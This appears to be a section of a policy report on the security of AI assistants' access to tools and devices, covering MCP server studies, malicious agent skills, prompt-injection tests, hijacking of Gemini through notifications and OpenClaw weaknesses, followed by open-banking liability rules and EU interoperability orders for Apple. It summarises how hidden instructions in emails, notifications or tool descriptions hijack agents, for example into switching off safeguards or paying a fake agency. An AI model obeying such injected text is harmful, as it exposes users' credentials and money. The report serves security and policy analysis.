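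Across the 640 open servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared, mostly from their names and descriptions, to run operating-system commands for anyone who asked. Of the 464 servers that answered on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later, but only 9 of the 41 that Padilla had rated most dangerous were.

Checking one tool at a time misses dangerous combinations. For example, a useful tool that opens files on the user's computer and another that uploads things to a website can together send a private file to a stranger. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI models to look for both single unsafe tools and unsafe combinations in 10,121 servers collected between April and July 2025. Their system produced 27,123 reports, nearly a third of them about combinations.

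Zha and colleagues then tried to reproduce 150 of the reports, from a sample of 100 servers, in a sealed test environment, and succeeded with 124. The 19 combinations they confirmed came from nine servers. Using only the last tool in the sequence did not produce the same effect in any of the 19. They warn that 27,123 is a count of reports and does not measure how common vulnerabilities are. They examined combinations only within a single server, whereas Marta's assistant would hold tools from many servers at once, in a mixture that no developer or certifier had examined.

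### Changes after approval

An approval refers to a particular version of a server, but many servers soon change. In Kraishan's census, 8,900 servers had published more than one version, and 51.1% of those had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that every identifier stayed the same while the content or destination changed. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published.

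The most worrying change is a move to another host, the computer that answers the assistant's requests. Kraishan found 370 servers (4.2%) that had moved while keeping their name in the registry. Most of these moves were surely routine, as when a developer switches hosting companies, but neither the registry nor the assistant can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of the tools, so it would not show if a tool that used to read appointments began to delete them.

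Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity weakness. Kraishan attributes both to careless development, which seems more likely than one causing the other. If that explanation is right, frequent silent changes would be a warning sign that anyone can see without reading code.

Criminals have already exploited the fact that a user's approval of an add-on can carry over after the add-on changes. In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported on malicious skills, which are add-ons that extend what an AI agent can do. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes how attackers copied real skills under similar names on a public registry, kept the copies harmless while downloads accumulated, then added instructions to steal credentials. One family reached 1.7 million installations, though Zenity stresses that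 this counts downloads, not victims. Vercel, which runs the registry, and Microsoft removed the skills, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still had to delete their own copies.

In a similar attack, thieves broke into the release process of a company that supplies memory for AI agents and published versions of its software that stole passwords and keys, according to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Hacker News. The separate memory store that some supporters of portability propose would need protection against the same kind of attack, because one compromised update could affect every assistant connected to it.

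### How assistants handle a malicious tool

Some AI assistants resist malicious tools much better than others. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues connected seven assistants, most of them made for programmers, to their own malicious server (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). Its four tools tried to read private files, record everything the user did, show a disguised link, and run a program from the internet.

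| Assistant | Attacks blocked | Attacks that partly worked | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Google's own Gemini CLI did only as well as two Anthropic products and Continue, a code editor extension. The table slightly overstates how secure Gemini CLI and Claude Code are. Both run in a text-only window that cannot show a disguised link, so they passed that test without having to detect the trick.

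The software around the model affected the results. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue and Cline all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Cline also used another model. Claude Desktop refused to read the private files, while Claude Code only partly protected them. Cline ran a program from the internet that the other three refused to run. In several cases the protection came from the model's refusal, not a technical barrier, so a provider that replaced the model could lose the protection without noticing.

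Huang and colleagues report a single outcome for each pairing, not a success rate, and all seven products have had a year of updates since. They also cite a larger test of 20 AI agents, in which misleading descriptions succeeded up to 72.8% of the time and every agent refused fewer than 3% of the attacks.

For now, carelessness is a more common problem in MCP servers than deliberately misleading descriptions, which seem to be rare. Kraishan's scanner found none in 14,353 servers, though it would have missed well-disguised ones. Padilla's automated tests flagged 47 of 414 servers for tool poisoning, but that category also includes servers whose list of tools changed unexpectedly, and Padilla cautions that such counts are estimates.

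### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the most popular experiment in giving an assistant wide access, also needed no mandate. It is an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes actions unprompted. People adopted it rapidly after its release in November 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026). DTI called the way people hand it their files and passwords insecure, and said many of them do not understand the agent they have connected.

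OpenClaw usually has the same privileges as the person who runs it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its main session is not sandboxed by default and that it can reach its own code. In theory, a hidden instruction in a file or search result could make it switch off its own security features. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) notes that users can also switch them off. TechSpot reports that version 2.0, released in August 2026, still leaves sandboxing off by default.

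Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email, …*, collected 162 relevant Reddit posts and 180 security reports from OpenClaw's GitHub page. They identified 521 weaknesses of 59 types, most often failures to control access and leaks of sensitive data. These are users' and developers' reports, not confirmed attacks. Some of the harm occurs without an attacker, as in one case they reconstruct, where a user asks the agent to find a fault in a project and the agent reads the settings files and repeats the passwords in its answer.

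OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, have been a bigger danger. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it examined from the first weeks were malicious. A skill has the same permissions as the agent, so a malicious one can reach everything the agent can. The rate across registries is much lower. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*, the security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and judged more than 3,000 malicious, or about one in 300.

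OpenClaw's security has improved. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits audited it and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity and none critical, and the developers have fixed those that needed action. But an audit cannot remove the danger that comes from the access people give it. A researcher told Fortune (2026) that such systems become more interesting and more dangerous as people give them more access.

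### Hijackings of the platform owner's own assistant

Researchers have hijacked Google's own assistant, which already has deep access to Android. Google argues that it should decide which assistants get that access.

On 3 June 2026, the security company SafeBreach showed that an ordinary notification could manipulate Gemini, according to *Vos notifications WhatsApp peuvent-elles retourner Google Gemini contre vous ?* (Baba Aissa, 2026). The attacker only had to send the victim a message, for example through WhatsApp or Slack (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*). When Gemini processed the notification, it could take the user's "yes" as permission for a request she had not heard. The attacker could then operate devices in her home, or change a number in her contacts so that her next call to a friend reached a fraudster.

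SafeBreach told Google about the flaw in August 2025. Google reduced the risk in mid-November by improving the classifiers that screen what Gemini reads, according to *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The flaw thus remained open for about three months, even though Google controls both the phone's software and the assistant.

Gizchina's *Android Lockscreen Bug Lets Gemini Send Texts Without Your PIN* (2026) reports another flaw in Gemini, which let anyone holding a locked Android 16 phone use the assistant to send text messages and restore app permissions that the owner had withdrawn. Google acknowledged the flaw in May, but a fix was still pending on 19 July, three days after the Commission's order.

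These cases do not show that Gemini is less safe than its rivals. Researchers have more reason to examine an assistant that comes with the phone, and no rival on Android has had comparable access for attackers to misuse. The evidence on OpenClaw and Cursor also does not show that outside assistants are less safe as a group. Both are tools for enthusiasts and programmers, and most of the attacks that worked on Cursor failed on Claude Desktop. Nobody has published a fair comparison, which would give Gemini and its rivals identical access to identical phones and count how often the same attacks worked.

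In these cases, owning the operating system did not prevent Gemini from being hijacked. It helped that Google could change its classifiers for every user at once. OpenAI and Anthropic can do the same because their models run on their own servers, whereas OpenClaw users have to install each update themselves. How quickly a provider can repair every copy of its assistant may therefore be a better criterion for access than whether it owns the phone's operating system.

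### Would a mandate make matters worse?

Mandates are not to blame for today's unsafe integrations. No mandate produced the servers in Kraishan's census or gave OpenClaw access to passwords. The Commission's Android order requires more vetting than the MCP registry does, at least for the restricted features.

A mandate could still add risk. A hijacked ChatGPT app can do little outside its sandbox on a phone that denies rivals deep access, but it could operate the user's other apps if a mandate gave it the restricted features. Whether total harm rises depends on what people would have done without the mandate.

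As an invented example, suppose that the yearly chance of a costly hijacking is 4% for someone who runs an agent with unrestricted access, 1% for someone with a certified assistant, and 0.5% for someone whose assistant stays in the sandbox. Suppose also that, in a population of 1,000, half of the people with unrestricted agents switch to certified assistants once these are available, as do 200 people who had kept their assistants in the sandbox.

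| People with unrestricted agents at the start | Hijackings avoided | Hijackings added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 fewer |
| 10 in 1,000 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.85 more |

With these numbers, the mandate reduces harm only if more than about 67 people in 1,000 would have used unrestricted agents. The real share among phone users is probably far lower, because OpenClaw runs on computers and most people have never installed it. In TechSpot's view, most people have already moved on to agents inside apps they pay for. The safety case for a mandate therefore depends less on protecting people from OpenClaw than on certification keeping the risk of deep access low and on the harm avoided when people are not all tied to one assistant.

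Some supporters of openness suggest that assistants offer their memory to competitors through MCP servers. A mandate to do this would need extra care, because the most common serious weakness in the census was a server that accepts requests from anyone, and a memory server with that fault would give strangers the user's private information. Large AI companies would be unlikely to make this mistake, but a mandate that covered small ones should at least require authentication.

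### What happens when the assistant asks permission

Most access schemes, including the Android order, rely on the user's consent. Consent fatigue, which Google's allies cited in opposing the order, could make that consent a weak safeguard. Huang and colleagues designed one of their attacks to exploit it, but they did not measure how often people approve requests without reading them, which leaves a large gap in the evidence.

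The worry seems reasonable. If Marta's assistant asked for permission 20 times a day, she would answer 7,300 requests a year. If one of them was malicious, she would have to notice it after thousands of harmless ones. The design of the request can make that harder. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop users had to scroll sideways to see everything a tool was about to receive, so a stolen password could be hidden past the edge of the window. Of the seven assistants, only Cline displayed this information clearly enough to earn the top rating.

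The Gemini hijacking exposed a failure that fatigue does not explain. Even a user who listened to every word could say "yes" to a question she had not heard, so asking more often would not have protected her. It would help if the phone, rather than the assistant, asked for approval and displayed the details of the action, such as the payee and the amount. The operating system's owner could provide this screen to every assistant on equal terms.

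Another remedy is to ask users for approval less often but at better moments. In OpenClaw 2.0, a one-time approval expires when an automation starts to behave differently, according to TechSpot. Kraishan wants assistants to seek new consent when a server moves to another host. Only 441 of the 16,627 changes between versions in the census were such moves, so users would see about 1 in 38 of the requests they would get if they had to approve every change. The drawback is that a server could turn hostile without moving.

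### Which defences work?

Researchers have proposed many defences but tested few of them. Akhond and colleagues gathered 543 suggestions of seven kinds from Reddit, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, running it in isolation and keeping passwords away from it. These are sensible, but users' recommendations don't show how much each one helps. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) says most research looks at one kind of attack or one component, not at an agent's whole operation.

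Automated scanning is the best-measured safeguard, and the results are discouraging. Zha and colleagues compared scanners on the same 100 servers and could confirm only 19% of the reports from a widely used rule-based scanner and 37% of those from an AI-based one. Their own system reached 83% but missed 43 genuine faults that the AI-based scanner found. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that a malicious add-on was still listed in November 2026 after passing three security scans. Zenity (2026) instead runs each skill in a contained environment and watches what it does. This should catch more, but a skill that stays harmless for a month would pass, and Zenity was promoting its own service.

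Safer default settings would probably prevent more harm for less effort. Kraishan and Padilla both trace most open servers to development tools that leave authentication off unless someone turns it on. Padilla compares this with Elasticsearch and Redis, two database products that once shipped with authentication off and needed a long clean-up afterwards. If the standard tools required authentication by default, a hobbyist would have to turn it off deliberately to create an open server.

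Unlike scans and filters, limits on access, such as keeping an assistant out of the user's banking app, don't depend on recognising an attack. OpenClaw 2.0 applies the same idea to passwords by keeping them out of the text the model reads. These limits make an assistant less useful, so OpenClaw's users often choose to do without them.

The Trail of Bits audit also found that a long-running task in OpenClaw could keep its permissions after the user had withdrawn them, and it recommended that the agent check its permissions again while it works. If an Android assistant had the same fault, a hijacked task could go on sending messages after Google had suspended the assistant's certificate. Certifiers could test for this before granting access by withdrawing a permission halfway through a task and checking whether the assistant stops.

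## What open banking shows about licensing and liability

An integration with a bank can lose a user money faster than most other integrations, and banks had to deal with unsafe connections long before AI assistants existed. Open banking rules require a bank to let outside companies read a customer's account, or start payments from it, if the customer agrees. Britain and the EU have had such rules since January 2018. They license the outside companies and set out in advance who refunds a fraudulent payment, which the rules on assistants have barely begun to do.

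### Lending out the password

Before the open banking rules, an app that showed people all their accounts in one place usually asked for their online-banking passwords. It then logged in as the customer and copied the figures off the screen, which the industry calls screen scraping. This required no help from the bank, but it gave the app far more access than it needed. A budgeting app that only had to read last month's spending could also have sent money to strangers. The bank saw an ordinary log-in, so it could not tell the app from the customer, or from a thief who had stolen the app's list of passwords. To revoke one app's access, a customer had to change her password, which cut off all the others too.

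Regulators wanted dedicated interfaces partly to increase competition. In 2016 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that only 3% of personal customers changed bank each year, and it hoped that apps able to compare accounts would make banks compete harder. A separate interface for outside companies is also safer. The bank can check which company is asking, share only what the customer has agreed to, and cut the company off without disturbing the customer's own access. Opening the banks by law could therefore improve security, because outside companies already had access to customers' accounts. Assistants on phones have much less access of this kind, because most have stayed inside the sandbox.

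### Who had to open, and to whom

The CMA's 2017 order applied to eight banks and a building society, the largest providers of current accounts in the United Kingdom, known collectively as the CMA9 (FF News, *UK reaches 7 million Open Banking users milestone*). They had to build interfaces to a common standard, which Open Banking Limited maintains. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) covers every bank that offers payment accounts online, but it set no single technical standard, so an app had to support many different interfaces to work across Europe.

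An outside company needs approval from a public authority, such as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in Britain. One that only reads accounts must register, while one that starts payments needs full authorisation and at least €50,000 in capital. Both must describe their security procedures and carry insurance or a similar guarantee against claims. Once a company is licensed, the bank cannot require a contract before giving it access. The bank may refuse access only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised use, and must report the refusal to the regulator, whereas Google has far more discretion over Android's certificates.

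To connect an app, the customer chooses what it may do, such as read the transactions in one account. The app then sends her to her bank, where she proves who she is. As with OAuth, the app never sees her password and instead receives a token, a digital key that she can cancel later.

PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication, which means at least two kinds of proof from something the customer knows, has or is, such as a password and a fingerprint. For an online payment, the approval must also be tied to the amount and the payee, so a thief who intercepts Marta's approval of a €40 supermarket payment cannot use it to send himself €400.

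Regulators had trouble deciding how often customers should have to renew an app's access to their bank accounts. At first, customers had to prove their identity to the bank every 90 days for each app, and an app stopped working if they didn't. In 2022 Britain let the app ask the customer to confirm instead, and the EU later lengthened its interval to 180 days. A rule for assistants would face the same trade-off between convenience and security, with more at stake on both sides, because a user might have a dozen integrations to renew and one forgotten connection could expose years of mail.

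### Who refunds first

Suppose a thief uses a licensed payment company to take €500 from Marta's account. She can complain to her bank without knowing which of the two companies was at fault. The bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, even though the payment company started the payment. The bank can then claim the money from the payment company if it was at fault, and the payment company has to prove that its part of the process worked properly.

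The customer may still have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused a lost or stolen card or phone, and all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The company's insurance matters because a bank that had refunded thousands of customers could otherwise have to seek repayment from a bankrupt start-up.

This arrangement gives each company some reason to prevent fraud, but it also gives banks a reason to make outside companies' services awkward to use, since banks pay first for those companies' failures and gain little from their growth. In 2020 the European Banking Authority published a list of obstacles that banks should remove, including unnecessary extra rounds of authentication.

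A bank's duty to refund a customer depends on whether the payment was unauthorised. If a fraudster on the telephone talks a customer into approving a transfer, the law generally treats it as authorised, and the bank need not refund it. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse most victims of such scams, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally.

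### What eight years produced

British open banking grew slowly and then steadily. The share of consumers and businesses using it rose from 1 in 17 in March 2021 to 1 in 5 in March 2025 (Open Banking Limited, *Open Banking Impact Report*). By its eighth anniversary it had more than 16.5 million user connections (Open Banking Limited, 2026) and 145 authorised outside companies (TechRepublic, *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users*, 2026). Customers made almost 33 million payments in November 2025 (Open Banking Limited, 2026), and total payments since the launch passed one billion in the summer of 2026 (Rolfe, *UK Open Banking passes One Billion payments milestone*, 2026).

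The number of "user connections" can exceed the number of people using open banking, because someone who uses several brands counts once for each, as The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* explains. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking in 2025* (2026) acknowledges that it cannot identify such people. The FCA's *Open banking* nevertheless refers to more than 16 million "users". Open banking also still accounts for under 1% of payments in Britain. Its 33 million payments a month come to about 400 million a year, while the trade body UK Finance counts close to 50 billion payments of all kinds annually.

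The main study of whether open banking brought in new companies is *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, by Tania Babina and colleagues, which covers 49 countries that had adopted open-banking policies. After governments adopted them, the number of venture-capital deals in financial technology rose by about half. In the study's British data, consumers got financial advice and credit through open banking, and small businesses formed new relationships with lenders. But the study also found that countries were more likely to adopt such policies where people already trusted financial start-ups, and that trust could have attracted investors anyway. Comparing the same country before and after the policy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the study's model, sharing data for advice benefits everyone, whereas sharing it for credit can raise prices for people who prefer to keep their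 data private.

The safety record is harder to judge because the British growth figures don't measure fraud. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that fraud in Europe took about 0.031% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023, and about 0.001% of the value of credit transfers. Open-banking payments are credit transfers, so they would tend to look about thirty times safer than card payments even if licensed companies contributed nothing to safety. However, large transfers between businesses lower the average fraud rate for credit transfers.

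Strong customer authentication also became compulsory for ordinary online payments in the same years, so a fall in fraud might have come from that rule rather than from the interfaces. The two authorities found that card fraud was about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. That is decent evidence that authentication reduces fraud, though fraudsters may also prefer foreign shops for other reasons. Isolating the effect of opening access would require comparing payments of the same size, to similar payees and with the same authentication, made with and without an outside company in the middle.

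### America without a rule

The United States tried to follow with a rule under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform, which gives consumers a right to their financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) completed the rule in October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some other companies, would have had to supply 24 months of transactions to any company the customer authorised. The rule mainly covered reading data and did not oblige banks to carry out payments at an outsider's request.

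The CFPB's open banking rule has never come into operation. Banks sued, and a court stayed the compliance dates on 29 October 2025 (CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*). Two months earlier, under new leadership, the bureau had reopened questions that included who may act for a consumer and whether banks may charge (CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025)). When the first deadline passed on 1 April 2026, the rule existed "on paper, but not in practice" (Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026)). In August the bureau sent a new proposal to the White House for review (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026)), but it had apparently not published the text by early December.

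The main dispute is over data-access fees, which the 2024 rule banned. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* cites a law firm's report that the bureau was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect the banks or the start-ups to sue, depending on what the bureau decides.

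JPMorgan Chase has already agreed fees with some data aggregators, companies such as Plaid that connect apps to banks, according to PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms*. Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025) quotes an employee's complaint that aggregators collect data several times a day even when the customer is not using the app, "massively taxing our systems". The article also cites Bank of America data showing that the bank's customers open their banking app about 20 times a month.

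The complaint seems to have some basis in Britain. In June 2026 outside companies made a record 2.81 billion calls, or requests to the banks' interfaces. TechRound reports about 17.5 million connections, which works out at about 160 calls each, or more than five a day. A single visit can need several calls, so this is not eight times as much work as a customer's own log-ins. An assistant that checked a user's balance before every suggestion would add to the load. A free allowance followed by a charge based on cost seems reasonable, but a bank that sets the charge itself can use it to price out competitors.

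Moure and colleagues cite open banking as evidence that secure interfaces are possible, whether through a market-led standard for reading data, as in the United States, or through regulation, as in Europe. Events in 2026 weaken the American example. American banks and their partners built a workable standard, but it has not stopped a bank from setting its own price or refusing a new kind of visitor.

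### American banks and AI agents

In October 2026 the new third party logging in to customers' accounts was the AI agent. *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (Collins, 2026) describes a warning that could have been about the budgeting apps of 2015. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) recounts an Axios report that banks had found agents using customers' own log-ins to operate in their accounts, and that some agents had contacted bank call centres. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

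The banks mostly responded by blocking agents. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Citi's statement that outside agents may not log in to an account or make transactions in it, although customers can still give read-only access to open-banking providers that Citi has approved. JPMorgan blocks some of the services that let agents move money using shared passwords, and says it is working on a safer method.

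Password sharing is as insecure as the banks say, and European regulators reached the same conclusion a decade ago, but in Europe banks had to build an alternative. American banks can block password sharing and take as long as they like to build a safe replacement, and they have a commercial reason to be slow. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more. An agent that moved $20,000 from an account paying nothing to one paying 4% would earn the customer $800 a year at her bank's expense.

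Several banks have also rewritten their terms. Citi's new terms treat anything an agent does with access the customer gave it as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to a South Korean news report (송, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, 2026). Wells Fargo's new terms followed on 24 November (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026).

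American law may support these terms in part. Regulation E, which protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it and has not told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that sharing a password therefore shifts the loss to the customer. The banks' position is weaker if the agent is hacked, because the customer never gave the hacker anything. A bank cannot use its terms to remove a customer's legal rights, so a court might well refuse to enforce Citi's clause in that case.

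### What carries over to assistants

| Part of open banking | Equivalent for an assistant | Where it stops fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Licence from a public authority | A regulator checks the provider's identity, security and insurance | The licence covers the company, while its AI model may change several times a year |
| Token in place of a password | The assistant has its own key, which the user can cancel | An assistant that works through the user's own browser or screen needs no key |
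| Consent to a stated purpose | The user lets it read one calendar, or spend up to a limit | "Sort out my trip" has no clear limits |
| Approval tied to amount and payee | The bank shows both before the money moves | Neither reveals that the assistant chose the wrong product |
| Bank refunds first | A company that can afford it repays the user, then pursues whoever was at fault | Nobody has agreed when an assistant's mistake makes a payment unauthorised |

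Open banking's approach to identity and consent transfers fairly well to AI assistants. An assistant's own key would identify it to the bank, much as registration would under Senator Warner's bill. British banks already offer variable recurring payments, which are close to the consent an assistant needs and now make up 16% of open-banking transactions, according to the FCA. The customer authenticates once and sets limits, and a licensed company can then make payments within them. If Marta allowed her assistant €80 per order and €250 a month at her supermarket, a hijacked assistant could waste at most €250 a month there and could not pay anyone else.

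Authentication needs more care on a phone. A password and a code sent to the phone are separate proofs only if one thief is unlikely to have both. An assistant with screen automation might open the bank's app, read the code from a message and type it in, so whoever controlled the assistant would control both. A fingerprint check would still keep the assistant out if the phone itself required it.

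The greatest difference between payment companies and AI assistants is how much they decide for the user. PSD2 forbids a company that starts payments from altering the amount, the payee or anything else about the transaction, and a regulator can check that the user's instruction arrives unchanged. Users want an AI assistant to choose the shop, the product and often the price, so it can carry out a payment correctly and still buy the wrong thing.

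### A ticket to the wrong San José

Suppose Marta, who is going to a wedding in Costa Rica, tells a third-party assistant to book the cheapest flight to San José on the 12th. The assistant buys her a non-refundable €640 ticket to San José, California. EU law gives her 14 days to return most goods bought online, but that right does not cover flights. The airline sold the ticket that the assistant ordered, so it owes her nothing unless its own rules allow a change.

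If the assistant paid through a licensed payment company, Marta's bank showed her the airline's name and €640, both of which she expected, and she approved the payment with her fingerprint. Her approval makes the payment authorised, so her bank does not have to refund it. The payment company did nothing wrong either.

Marta's remaining option is a claim against the assistant's provider. She can argue that a competent assistant would have asked which San José she meant, and the provider can reply that her words fitted both. The provider's terms probably limit its liability. EU law can strike out unfair terms and requires digital services to be fit for their purpose, but it leaves compensation for a loss like this largely to national courts. The EU's new product-liability directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026, though it covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data,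 not a wasted fare. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. Few people would go to court over €640, so Marta would bear the loss unless the provider chose to compensate her.

If she had let the assistant spend up to €800 on travel without asking, the limit would cap her loss but weaken her case against the bank, because a €640 ticket is the kind of payment she would have agreed to in advance.

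A hijacking changes the answer. Say an email about the wedding contains hidden text telling the assistant to book through a certain travel agency, which does not exist. Several outcomes are possible, depending on how the money moved:

| How the assistant paid | Who pays first | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Marta approved the false agency's name and the amount in her bank's app | Marta, or in Britain usually the two banks | The same |
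| It used a standing permission limited to named airlines | Nobody, because the bank rejects the payment | Nobody |
| It used a standing permission that named no payees | Disputed; her bank, if the payment counts as unauthorised | Her bank or the assistant's provider |
| It logged in with a shared password at a US bank with terms like Citi's | The customer | The customer, unless a court rejects the terms |

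The European refund system breaks down in the third row's case. Marta never agreed to pay a false travel agency, but she did agree to let the assistant choose whom to pay. If her bank refunded her, it would normally seek compensation from the licensed company that started the payment. But that company could prove that it had passed on the assistant's order correctly. The error happened earlier, at the assistant's provider, which may have no payment licence, no insurance and no duty to compensate the bank.

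Card payments would change the details. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a Clearing House conference in November said American credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. A New York enforcement attorney on hand said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A hijacked assistant clearly does so. It is debatable whether Marta's first assistant did, and her bank could not settle the question, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer asked for. The provider has that evidence, so a fair rule would make it produce the record of the user's instructions or bear the loss, much as PSD2 makes a payment company prove that its systems worked.

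Such a rule would probably be affordable for ordinary mistakes. If one user in a thousand lost €640 this way each year, full refunds would cost a provider 64 cents per user. At one in a hundred, they would cost €6.40, compared with $240 a year for a subscription like Marta's. Hijackings are harder to insure because many can happen at once. If the same hidden instruction worked on a million users in one day, refunds would total €640 million, which no small provider could pay and few insurers would agree to cover.

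## What happened when iOS and WhatsApp had to open

Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required Apple to open iOS, and Meta to open WhatsApp, to companies they did not choose. The Act has no equivalent of open banking's licences and refund rules. Apple's and Meta's duties did not concern AI assistants at first, but the two companies have already made most of the arguments that Google is now making about Android.

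### Nine iPhone features

On 19 March 2025 the Commission adopted two decisions on what Article 6(7) requires of Apple. One covers nine features that connect an iPhone to devices such as watches, headphones and televisions. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* gives the deadlines:

| Feature | What another maker's device or app can do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NFC reader/writer mode | Pass payment-card details to a ring or bracelet | End of 2025 |
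| Automatic Wi-Fi connection | Join networks saved on the iPhone | End of 2025, with more data by June 2026 |
| Fast peer-to-peer Wi-Fi | Exchange large files directly with the iPhone | With iOS 26 |
| Notifications | Show the iPhone's notifications and react to them | 1 June 2026 |
| Proximity pairing | Pair when the user brings it near the iPhone | 1 June 2026 |
| Automatic audio switching | Move headphones between a phone and a computer | 1 June 2026, with one function by June 2027 |
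| Background execution | Keep its iPhone app working out of sight | End of 2026 |
| Close-range file transfer | Offer an alternative to Apple's AirDrop | End of 2026 |
| Media casting | Offer an alternative to Apple's AirPlay | End of 2026 |

Any maker of connected devices can use these features for free. Apple has to document the interfaces, share new functions when its own products get them, and avoid adding extra steps for other companies' customers.

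The second decision covers requests for access to other iOS features. Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible and up to 24 months to release a solution. If Apple rejects the request, the developer can appeal to a review board inside Apple, which has 30 working days to answer. An independent conciliator then has three months to make a recommendation, which binds Apple only if both sides accept it. A developer could therefore spend up to about five months contesting a refusal without overturning it.

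The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) thinks the Commission was too lenient. FSFE (2025) objected to the long deadlines and to a duty to document interfaces that was weaker than it had hoped. More than a year later, FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) said that developers still faced uncertainty, delays and refusals. FSFE is collecting complaints to support the Commission against Apple in court, so its account does not show how often Apple refuses. But it suggests that a right to ask for access is much less useful than a list of features with dates.

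### Apple's privacy objections

Apple says the rules will give "data-hungry companies" sensitive information. In a statement that 9to5Mac reproduces, it complains that companies have asked for the content of users' notifications and a full history of the Wi-Fi networks stored on their phones, data that Apple itself cannot see.

The Commission requires Apple to share the names and passwords of saved Wi-Fi networks. The names could show that someone has stayed at a particular hotel or visited a particular clinic, and the passwords would let a dishonest company within range onto that person's home network.

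Notifications are more awkward, because a watch cannot display one without receiving its text. Suppose Marta's brother Rui has an iPhone and buys a cheap watch from a company he has never heard of. The Commission's measures let him choose which notifications each device shows, so he can exclude his bank's app. But if his bank sends login codes by text message, the watch will receive them along with messages from his friends.

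Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that "nothing in the DMA requires companies to lower their privacy standards", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Apple can keep its own standards, but the watchmaker's may be lower. Under the narrow reading of "integrity" that the Commission adopted in 2025, Apple may not turn a company away out of distrust. Rui would have to rely on data-protection law, which is usually enforced after the harm is done.

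Apple can also avoid sharing a feature by removing it. Press reports in November 2025 said it would stop copying saved Wi-Fi networks from iPhones to Apple Watches in the EU. This would treat all watches equally by taking the feature away from Apple Watch owners.

### The court cases

Apple is challenging both decisions in the EU's General Court (cases T-354/25 and T-359/25). It argues that the Commission exceeded its powers and breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025). The court had not ruled on either case when it let FSFE join the second in May 2026, according to FSFE's *DMA* (2026).

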